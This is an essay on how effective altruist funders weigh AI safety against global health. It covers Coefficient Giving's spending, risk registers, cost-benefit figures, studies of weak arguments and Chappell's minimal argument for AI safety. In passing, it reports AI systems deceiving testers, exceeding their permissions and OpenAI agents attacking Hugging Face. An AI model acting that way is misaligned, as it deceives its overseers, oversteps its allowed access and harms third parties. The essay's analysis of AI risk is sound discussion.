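Some critics doubt that every worldview on the list deserves a share. *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* examines an older version that separates longtermism, near-term work that includes animals, and near-term work for humans only. Its author doesn't find it especially plausible to ignore either animals or future people, and worries that the humans-only group lacks a proper philosophical basis. If so, traditional global health charities need a better defence than being on the list. This could be the quality of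 their evidence, which is closer to how Coefficient Giving now describes its global health worldview.

The case for AI safety doesn't have to rely on a longtermist worldview either. On Ord's estimate of the risk, AI safety work can do more good than bednets even if only people alive today count. Coefficient Giving's description of global catastrophic risk is consistent with this argument, since it includes events that "could cause extraordinary harm" as well as those that would permanently limit humanity's potential.

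### Where Coefficient Giving's money goes

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50% and its highest total so far. He says over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money.

| Amount | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
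| Over $1 billion | 2025 | All causes |
| Over $400 million | 2025 | Improving the lives of people and farm animals |
| $1 billion | 2026 | GiveWell's recommendations |

The second row comes from Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) and counts grants approved. The first row may count money differently. If both 2025 figures count it the same way, about $600 million was left for everything else. That would include other catastrophic risks as well as AI safety, so it is at best a rough upper limit on AI safety spending.

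Coefficient Giving's commitment to GiveWell for 2026 is about as large as all the funding it directed in 2025. GiveWell itself had committed over $400 million by July and expected its total for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder to have taken up AI risk on speculative arguments, is therefore also giving more than ever to the best-measured work in global health.

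Its grants fall at different points in this range. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes how its author used to avoid projects of middling risk, such as policy advocacy and scientific research, because they seemed to offer neither the quick feedback of bed nets nor the enormous potential of work on catastrophic risks. The author now thinks there are high-impact grants at every level of risk.

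### Whether funders still do the sums

Thorstad complains that explicit cost-effectiveness analysis has declined as effective altruists have moved towards speculative causes. The 2016 decision on AI partly supports this. Karnofsky discussed importance, neglectedness and tractability at length, but he based his case on judgements about each, not on an estimate of lives saved per dollar. A judgement that a cause is "outstanding" is much harder for an outsider to check than GiveWell's figure for nets, which they can check line by line.

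One reply, from Karnofsky's post on worldviews, is that most of the inputs to such a calculation would be "very poorly grounded and non-robust", and that it is unclear how much weight the result would deserve. That is a good reason not to treat the result as decisive, but a weaker reason not to publish it, because a rough calculation shows readers which guess the conclusion depends on. In the billion-dollar comparison, that guess was the share of the risk that the money would remove.

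### Advisers: one ranking or many

The career advice group 80,000 Hours has long ranked risks from advanced AI at or near the top of its list of problems. In 2025 it announced that it would focus mainly on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence, which it thought might arrive by 2030. It kept its existing material on other problems.

One person choosing a career can reasonably concentrate on a single cause, much as Karnofsky's small donor can. But an organisation that advises many thousands of people is more like a large funder, because each additional person it sends into AI safety is likely to add less than the one before. Focusing its advice on AI safety is easier to justify if the field can still absorb many more people, or if it has only a few years in which to use them.

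Rethink Priorities has built tools that leave the ranking to the user. In its *moral parliament*, users give each worldview a number of delegates in proportion to their credence in it, then choose how the delegates decide on a budget. That choice matters a great deal, as a made-up parliament shows. It has 50 delegates for near-term human welfare, 30 for animals and 20 for the long-term future. Each group values only its favourite project, where a dollar does 10, 100 or 10,000 units of good respectively, as that group measures it.

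| How the parliament decides | Nets | Hen campaigns | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest group decides | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each group spends its own share | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Highest expected value, units taken at face value | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Highest expected value, each group's favourite counted as 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every row has the same delegates with the same opinions. The last two rows differ only in whether 10,000 units under one worldview count as 1,000 times as much as 10 units under another. Coefficient Giving doubts anyone can make that comparison. The choice of method can also change the result with real inputs, as in the exercise where one user's budget went mostly to global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risks, depending on the method used.

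A companion tool builds a portfolio of causes. Users enter how cost-effective each cause is, how quickly its returns diminish and how they feel about risk, and the tool divides a budget accordingly. Both tools rely on users' own inputs, but they let users see which of their opinions most affect the results.

### How a government registers unlikely disasters

Governments also rank risks, usually to prepare for emergencies. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register places each acute risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. In the 2023 edition, the lowest level of likelihood was below 0.2% and the highest was above 25%. These were the chances of an event happening within two years for deliberate attacks and within five years for other dangers.

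Such a grid represents existential risks poorly. The highest impact level began at just over 1,000 deaths, so an accident that killed 2,000 people would get the same impact rating as a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country, more than 30,000 times as many. Officials also assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely versions of an event. A severe pandemic can therefore rank near the top, but the grid omits a pandemic that ends humanity.

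AI's position on the grid would depend on whose estimate officials used. Ord's 10% over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.5% over five years, which falls in the second-lowest level of likelihood. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.02% over five years, well within the lowest level. The 2023 register avoided the problem by listing AI among "chronic" risks, which it kept off the grid. These limits are acceptable in a document meant for emergency planners, who need to know how many hospital beds to prepare, but a government can't use the grid to decide how much to spend on preventing the very worst outcomes.

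### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments already have a suitable method in standard cost-benefit analysis that counts only the country's present citizens. They think this analysis would justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes. In their view, democratic governments can't base policy on strong longtermism, because it would demand extreme sacrifices that most citizens would reject. They expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would.

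The method depends on what people pay for their own safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values of roughly this size to judge safety rules.

Suppose, using figures close to Shulman and Thornley's, that the United States spends $400 billion over a decade and cuts the risk of an existential catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that saves 330,000 American lives in expectation, assuming the catastrophe would have killed everyone. Valued at $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.3 trillion, over eight times the cost. The programme would break even if it cut the risk by 0.012 percentage points.

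Whether that is realistic depends on how large the risk is to begin with. Shulman and Thornley draw on published estimates such as Ord's. The table shows three estimates of the total risk from all causes, each spread evenly over time.

| Estimate of total risk | Average risk per decade | Share that $400 billion must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 1 in 6 this century | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament, 6% by 2100 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
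| Median superforecaster in the same tournament, 1% by 2100 | 0.13% | 9% |

The programme is an easy choice on Ord's figure, provided the money does any good. On the superforecasters' figure, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would remove more than three-quarters of the decade's risk, which is hard to believe. Removing 9% of it is more plausible, but somebody would have to show how. Ord's estimate also includes catastrophes that people survive, so multiplying it by the whole population overstates the deaths.

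A programme could pass this test and still rank below malaria nets for a foundation that values every life equally. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $50,000 each, whereas nets save a life for $4,000 to $5,500. The American government would approve the programme because it values an American life at about $10 million and has few other ways to save so many lives for so little money. The foundation, however, could save more lives per dollar by buying nets.

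## Whether accepting weak arguments helps or harms the case for AI safety

When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, new information could easily have overturned its reasons, and a stricter funder would have waited. People who want more work on AI safety can be grateful that it tolerated such uncertainty, but the same tolerance could also hurt them. It might lead funders to accept every other frightening story, put off the people they hope to persuade, or leave mistakes uncorrected because nobody checks for them. A weak argument can deserve a little weight from a careful reader and still make a speech less convincing, so the effects on belief, on audiences and on the debate should be assessed separately.

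### Acting on thin evidence

The main reason to tolerate weak arguments is that evidence about a new danger usually comes late. Most of the evidence that AI systems deceive testers or exceed their permissions came in 2025 and 2026. A funder who had waited for it would have started nearly ten years after Open Philanthropy, and it takes years to train researchers. If Open Philanthropy had waited, Redwood Research, which it helped to start, might not have existed when OpenAI needed outside help after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

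Hindsight makes this example more persuasive than it should be. Someone in the 1960s who trusted the early warnings about overpopulation would have prepared for a catastrophe that never came.

A low credence that a danger is real can justify researching it even when it doesn't justify spending money to reduce it. Suppose a funder has $100 million, enough to save 25,000 lives with malaria nets at $4,000 per life. Spending it to reduce a speculative danger would save 200,000 lives if the danger is real and none if it isn't. Without further research, the funder should choose the danger over nets only if its credence that the danger is real is above 12.5%. But if a $2 million study would settle whether the danger is real, the study is worth paying for once that credence passes about 0.3%. At a credence of 5%, paying for the study and then choosing saves about 33,000 lives in expectation, 8,000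 more than buying nets at once.

Few studies settle a question like this. If the study had only a 10% chance of answering it and otherwise revealed nothing, the credence needed to justify the study would rise to about 3%. Accepting weak arguments is therefore most useful for dangers that research can clarify, and AI takeover may not be one of them.

The case against accepting weak arguments is that a standard loose enough to admit AI risk also admits rival risks. Thorstad's naming game showed how easily people can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, but a fairer test is a danger that some people already worry about, such as contact with hostile aliens. Astronomers have deliberately sent radio messages towards other stars since at least 1974, and a hostile civilisation might receive one and be able to destroy humanity. Research could conceivably help, and the evidence would stay thin until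 the aliens replied, by which time it might be too late.

If a funder takes AI risk seriously only because the story is coherent, the stakes are extreme and nobody has disproved it, the funder must take the risk of hostile aliens just as seriously. Extinction is equally bad whatever causes it, so the stakes give no reason to favour AI. If a hundred stories passed this test and the funder divided its money equally among them, AI safety would get 1% of the money.

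A standard based on credence separates AI catastrophe from the alien attack. Companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI systems, some of those systems have already attacked another company, and the median AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Decades of searching have found no sign of any alien civilisation. If a funder gave AI catastrophe a credence of 1% and the alien attack one in a million, only AI catastrophe would pass the 0.3% threshold for a decisive study.

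The argument that messaging aliens could lead to human extinction may still justify a cheap precaution. A one in a million chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and it costs almost nothing to stop sending messages. A funder can therefore accept a weaker argument for a cheap precaution than for a large expense. Funders who accept weak arguments will consider AI risk, but AI safety needs better evidence than competing causes to get most of the budget.

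### Adding weak arguments to strong ones

Hearing a weak but independent argument for a claim should make a careful reader slightly more confident in it, but it may make audiences less confident. Kokotajlo (2023), in *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, reports a suggestion by Ronny Fernandez that people judge a claim by the average quality of the arguments for it, when they should add the arguments up or go by the best one. Fernandez worried that turning a complicated thesis like AI risk into a social movement would lower the average quality of the arguments for it, so its opponents would seem more reasonable even if the best arguments were very good.

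Kokotajlo recognised the pattern from his own conversations. When people asked why he expected advanced AI soon, he would list his reasons from most to least important, and often felt he should have stopped after two. A commenter suggested another explanation, that people reply to the most dubious thing they hear because they have the most to say about it, which they might do without averaging the arguments.

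*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) tested the idea in four experiments. Participants read a short text that gave either one strong argument for a proposal or the same argument after three or four weaker ones, then rated the proposal on a five-point scale. The last column of the table gives the difference between the two groups' ratings in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

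| Proposal | Participants in the experiment | Rating with the strong argument alone | Rating with other arguments added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renovate a cultural centre | 153 | 3.88 | 4.22 | +0.45 |
| Reroute a railway | 172 | 3.75 | 3.47 | −0.33 |
| Renovate a swimming pool | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 | −0.39 |
| Annual health check, clearly weak arguments added | 123 | 3.56 | 3.11 | −0.45 |
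| Annual health check, moderate arguments added | the same 123 | 3.56 | 4.07 | +0.54 |

The strong argument for the health check was that it could detect heart disease early. Adding moderate arguments, such as advice on diet, strengthened the case, but adding clearly weak ones, such as a free video about cholesterol or a break from one's daily routine, damaged it.

Participants rated the cultural centre's supposedly weak arguments at 3.1 to 3.3 out of 5, closer to moderate, which could explain why it seems to be an exception. Obermaier and Koch came up with this explanation after seeing the result, but then tested it with the health check, which makes it more convincing. The swimming pool result is less certain because its p-value of 0.02 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would roughly double it.

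Judging a case by the average strength of its arguments can be reasonable. As Fernandez pointed out, someone who offers a terrible argument is probably a poor judge of arguments, so their best one may have a hidden flaw. Suppose a listener can't check a strong argument, but would give its conclusion a 30% probability if the speaker is careful and 10% if not. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the speaker is careful, her credence in the conclusion is 26%. If the speaker then makes a terrible argument and she lowers that chance to 30%, her credence falls to 16%, although nobody has refuted the strong argument. A listener who can check the strong argument herself has much less reason to change her mind.

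### How much attention the audience pays

The number of arguments also affects how persuasive they are. *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) describes an experiment, published by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in 1984, in which undergraduates read an editorial giving three or nine arguments for a campus policy, either all strong or all weak. Students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whatever their quality. Students with more at stake read more carefully, and found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three. Catapano reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

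Adding more good arguments doesn't always make a case more persuasive. Catapano and two colleagues showed participants an Instagram story recommending a brand of coffee for either three or nine reasons, and analysed 369 responses. Participants who saw nine reasons thought the person posting was more expert but also more biased, and the two impressions largely cancelled out. Ratings of the coffee rose slightly, but interest in trying it didn't. Two further experiments, with 374 and 969 participants, found no overall benefit from reading ten positive restaurant reviews by the same person instead of one.

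Weak arguments can rouse people who already agree. *How weak arguments can make a more effective call to arms* (Jarrett, 2013) reports four studies by Omair Akhtar, David Paunesku and Zakary Tormala. In one, 165 Americans read weak or strong arguments from other voters for re-electing Barack Obama. His supporters were more eager to persuade others after reading the weak ones, apparently because they felt they could do better themselves. In another study, opponents of a vegetarian school cafeteria who were unsure of their view tended to write longer messages opposing the cafeteria after reading weak arguments for their own side. People who already felt confident didn't respond this way. Jarrett gives no effect sizes, and the studies measured how willing people were to campaign, not whether they became more convinced.

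These findings apply only partly to AI risk. The added arguments in *The paradox of argument strength* were weak because they offered trivial benefits, such as a video from the hospital, though nobody doubted that the video would be sent. Arguments for AI risk are usually weak because the reasons to expect the outcome are uncertain or loosely stated, though the outcome would matter enormously. The topics tested were also unfamiliar and fairly unimportant to participants, and the weak arguments always came first. Obermaier and Koch suggest that people who care more about a topic might view weak arguments more favourably, while Petty and Cacioppo's finding suggests that such people would judge them more harshly.

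The safest conclusion is that the effect of weak arguments depends on how closely the audience examines them. A foundation's research staff will probably read closely, so an advocate who adds poor arguments to a good case risks weakening it. With voters who are paying little attention, poor arguments may do less harm and may even help. AI Impacts' list of ten arguments for existential risk, with counterarguments, could therefore be useful to someone investigating the question but work poorly as a leaflet.

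### Tests of AI-risk messages

Several studies have tested messages about AI risk directly, with mixed results. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a casual poll of the American public. The researchers wanted to know whether the arguments they found least convincing would also fail with other people. They ran four rounds because the results were "very confusing".

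*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the effect of a March 2026 talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and a subsequent discussion that included counterarguments. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions before and after. The paper breaks down the change in their average estimate by how familiar they were with the topic.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
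|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but those figures exaggerate the change because people chose from broad ranges. The mean rose by only about six percentage points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers' estimates may have changed most because the arguments were new to them, or because they were least able to spot gaps in the arguments. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend the talk, and Soares, who gave it, also co-wrote the study.

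Short texts can also raise concern. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a roughly three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read a warning may feel they ought to report an effect, and the pilot doesn't show whether the concern lasted.

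Concern doesn't always lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising them in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the best. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. Most of its authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, and they were looking for messages that get people to act. The result is compatible with polls cited in the paper, in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

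A campaign about jobs may win support for rules that also reduce existential risk. But people who join it haven't learned anything new about the chance of an AI takeover, so the campaign's growth isn't evidence that a takeover is more likely, though its supporters could mistake it for evidence.

Weak arguments can hurt the other side too. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that a "techno-optimistic" script contained many weak arguments, and that respondents didn't believe many of its claims about miraculous improvements in health.

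To learn how a weak argument affects a strong one presented with it, researchers would have to randomly show some people the best argument for AI risk alone and others the same argument with weaker ones added. Measuring people's views before and after one event, or comparing one theme with another, doesn't show this effect. Researchers already use related designs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of three warnings about technology or an article on AI that avoided existential risk. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a set of "Doomsday" articles to check whether a single reading session could change people's views at all.

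### Where the critics were

It is hard to judge an argument that few people have tried to refute. One reader of Garfinkel's 2018 talk complained of knowing nobody who was both qualified to attack the arguments for AI risk and seriously committed to doing so. Machine learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments were obviously misguided and didn't spend much time on them, and Karnofsky had changed sides. Another reader wanted critics who would still be defending or revising their objections two years later. But someone who had written sceptically about AI risk said it was frustratingly hard to get a reply.

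Others discussed whether the lack of critics was evidence for the danger. That depends on how many capable people would have bothered to object. If 2 + 2 didn't equal 4, someone would have noticed, because everyone relies on it, but a flaw in an obscure argument about future machines could easily go unnoticed for years.

The complaint is less fair now that Grace, Thorstad, titotal, and Narayanan and Kapoor have published detailed criticisms and supporters have answered some of them. But people still have little reason to build a career on the arguments unless they find them convincing.

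If people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to work on AI safety, agreement within the field can look like much better evidence than it is. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments and 100 of them conclude that the risk is above 10%. If 80 of those 100 go to work on AI safety, along with 18 of the other 900, over 80% of the field will put the risk above 10%, compared with only 10% of everyone who studied the arguments.

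A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* describes a disagreement over how much weight to give specialists' estimates. In 2017, 80,000 Hours put the chance of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at between 1% and 10%. The commenter had concluded from private correspondence that over 80% of specialists put it above 10%, and criticised 80,000 Hours for leaving most specialists' view out of its range. 80,000 Hours should have raised its estimate towards theirs if they had special knowledge, but it was right to be more cautious if they had become specialists because they already believed in the danger.

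### "Even a 1% chance"

Many supporters tell doubters that AI deserves attention even if the chance of catastrophe is only 1%. Some advocates think this argument puts people off. Conspiracy theorists, sellers of miracle cures and promoters of get-rich-quick schemes all ask people to act on a small chance of something huge. Most people can't investigate every such claim, so they learn to ignore them all. One reader of blogs critical of effective altruism says many commenters there believe the movement's case for AI safety rests on a tiny chance of disaster, and treat this as a kind of trick.

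The evidence for this reaction is anecdotal, and people who comment on critical blogs may already have disliked effective altruism. But the reaction fits Catapano's finding that an audience's suspicion of the speaker can cancel out the effect of good arguments.

Some advocates reply that hardly anyone who has studied the risk thinks it is tiny. They argue that people who believe the danger is substantial should say so, because pretending to rely on a 1% chance misleads the audience and makes the case sound like Pascal's mugging. This is good advice about honesty, but the reply overstates the agreement. Other readers pointed out that some well-informed sceptics put the risk at around 1% or lower. The AI Impacts surveys, with medians of 5% and 10%, support the reply better than opinion among people in AI safety does, because their samples weren't limited to people who had chosen to work on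 safety.

Relying on a low threshold for action also weakens the debate, because critics have less reason to take part if persuading people would change nothing. Suppose a critic spends a year on the arguments and persuades a supporter to lower her credence in an existential catastrophe from AI from 20% to 2%. If she holds that 1% is enough to act on, her conclusion doesn't change and the critic may feel he has wasted his time. If she instead uses her credence to decide how much to spend on safety work, his success matters because the expected benefit of that work falls tenfold, all else equal.

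### An argument without astronomical numbers

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to show how little the case needs. He finds it hard to tell why some philosophers dismiss AI risk. They might think the risk is negligible, or they might think people should ignore it even if it isn't. His post, subtitled *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, asks them which of these premises they reject:

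1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and there is at least a 1% chance that it will arrive within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive its arrival.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people could gradually lose control of their future.
4. Society shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is such a risk.

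He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. The argument doesn't depend on 10^24 future lives or a time of perils, so objections to those don't affect it. It also doesn't conflict with Thorstad's result that a higher risk doesn't make reducing it more valuable, because it doesn't depend on the value of the long-term future. It avoids most of the alien problem too, since a signal would take over four years to reach even the nearest star, and a message sent today could hardly bring an attack within a decade.

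One commenter rejected the first premise. He argued that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade, and that language models lack abilities it would need, such as identifying skills they lack and learning them efficiently. He compared today's excitement with that of the 1840s, when people discussed whether Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could carry out "conceptions of intelligence", a century before the first general-purpose electronic computer.

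Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade of surprising progress, when many experts take the possibility seriously, than in an average one. People in the 1840s could reasonably have hoped for rapid progress while being 99% sure they would soon hit an obstacle. Another commenter reached a similar figure by starting with a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century. That averages 2.5% per decade, and dividing it by five for the next decade still leaves 0.5%. The commenter admitted that 25% might be far too high. But forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to doubt anyone who is more than 99% sure that superintelligence is over a decade away.

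A third commenter thought people should defer to climate scientists, but not in the same way to those who expect human-level AI soon, because nobody can test a claim such as a 2% chance of it within a decade. Over a billion people believe in Hinduism, including far more professors than expect such AI soon, and the commenter asked whether people should therefore give its account of the universe more than a 1% chance. The commenter who had started from 25% replied that building such an AI wouldn't break any known law of physics, and that some of the world's largest companies are trying to do it. Those companies profit from sounding optimistic, so their spending is better evidence than their statements. Investors can be wrong too, but the alien story lacks this kind of evidence.

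The fourth premise depends on what "neglect" means. One commenter put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at 1 in 10 million. He still wanted some investigation and precautions, but didn't think doing more was urgent. People who would spend very different amounts on addressing the risk may therefore accept the same argument.

### What the minimal argument leaves out

A funder who accepts every premise still doesn't know whether to rank AI first. The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that it causes a catastrophe, and "can't be confident" could mean a 10% chance of disaster or a 50% one. The table shows results for several values that fit the argument, counting only the 8 billion people now alive and assuming that a catastrophe would kill them all. For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that a billion dollars spent on bed nets saves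 250,000 lives.

| Chance of superintelligence within a decade | Chance that it then causes a catastrophe | Total risk | Lives saved if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | Lives saved if it removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 4 million | 400,000 |

AI safety beats nets in half of these cases. The argument gives no reason to prefer one column to the other, because it doesn't address how much good safety work does. The commenter who raised the Analytical Engine also questioned the value of safety work. He thought AI risk was no longer neglected, since major companies and some governments take it seriously, and that researchers can't make a technology safe before it exists. Chappell said he didn't know enough about AI safety research to comment on that point.

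He never claimed that the argument makes AI the top priority. In a footnote, he accepts that there is plenty of room to disagree about how to respond, and says he is addressing people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all. Government cost-benefit analysis, which also counts only present people, doesn't settle whether AI should come first either.

Other dangers satisfy much the same premises. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could also kill an enormous number of people within a decade, and few people would confidently put the chance of either below 1%. To rank AI above them, a supporter needs evidence that the minimal argument was designed to do without, such as how likely each catastrophe is and what another dollar would achieve. The commenter who started from 25% defended Chappell's reasoning at length, but he didn't know how much of effective altruists' money should go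 to AI safety, and he gives his own to animal welfare.
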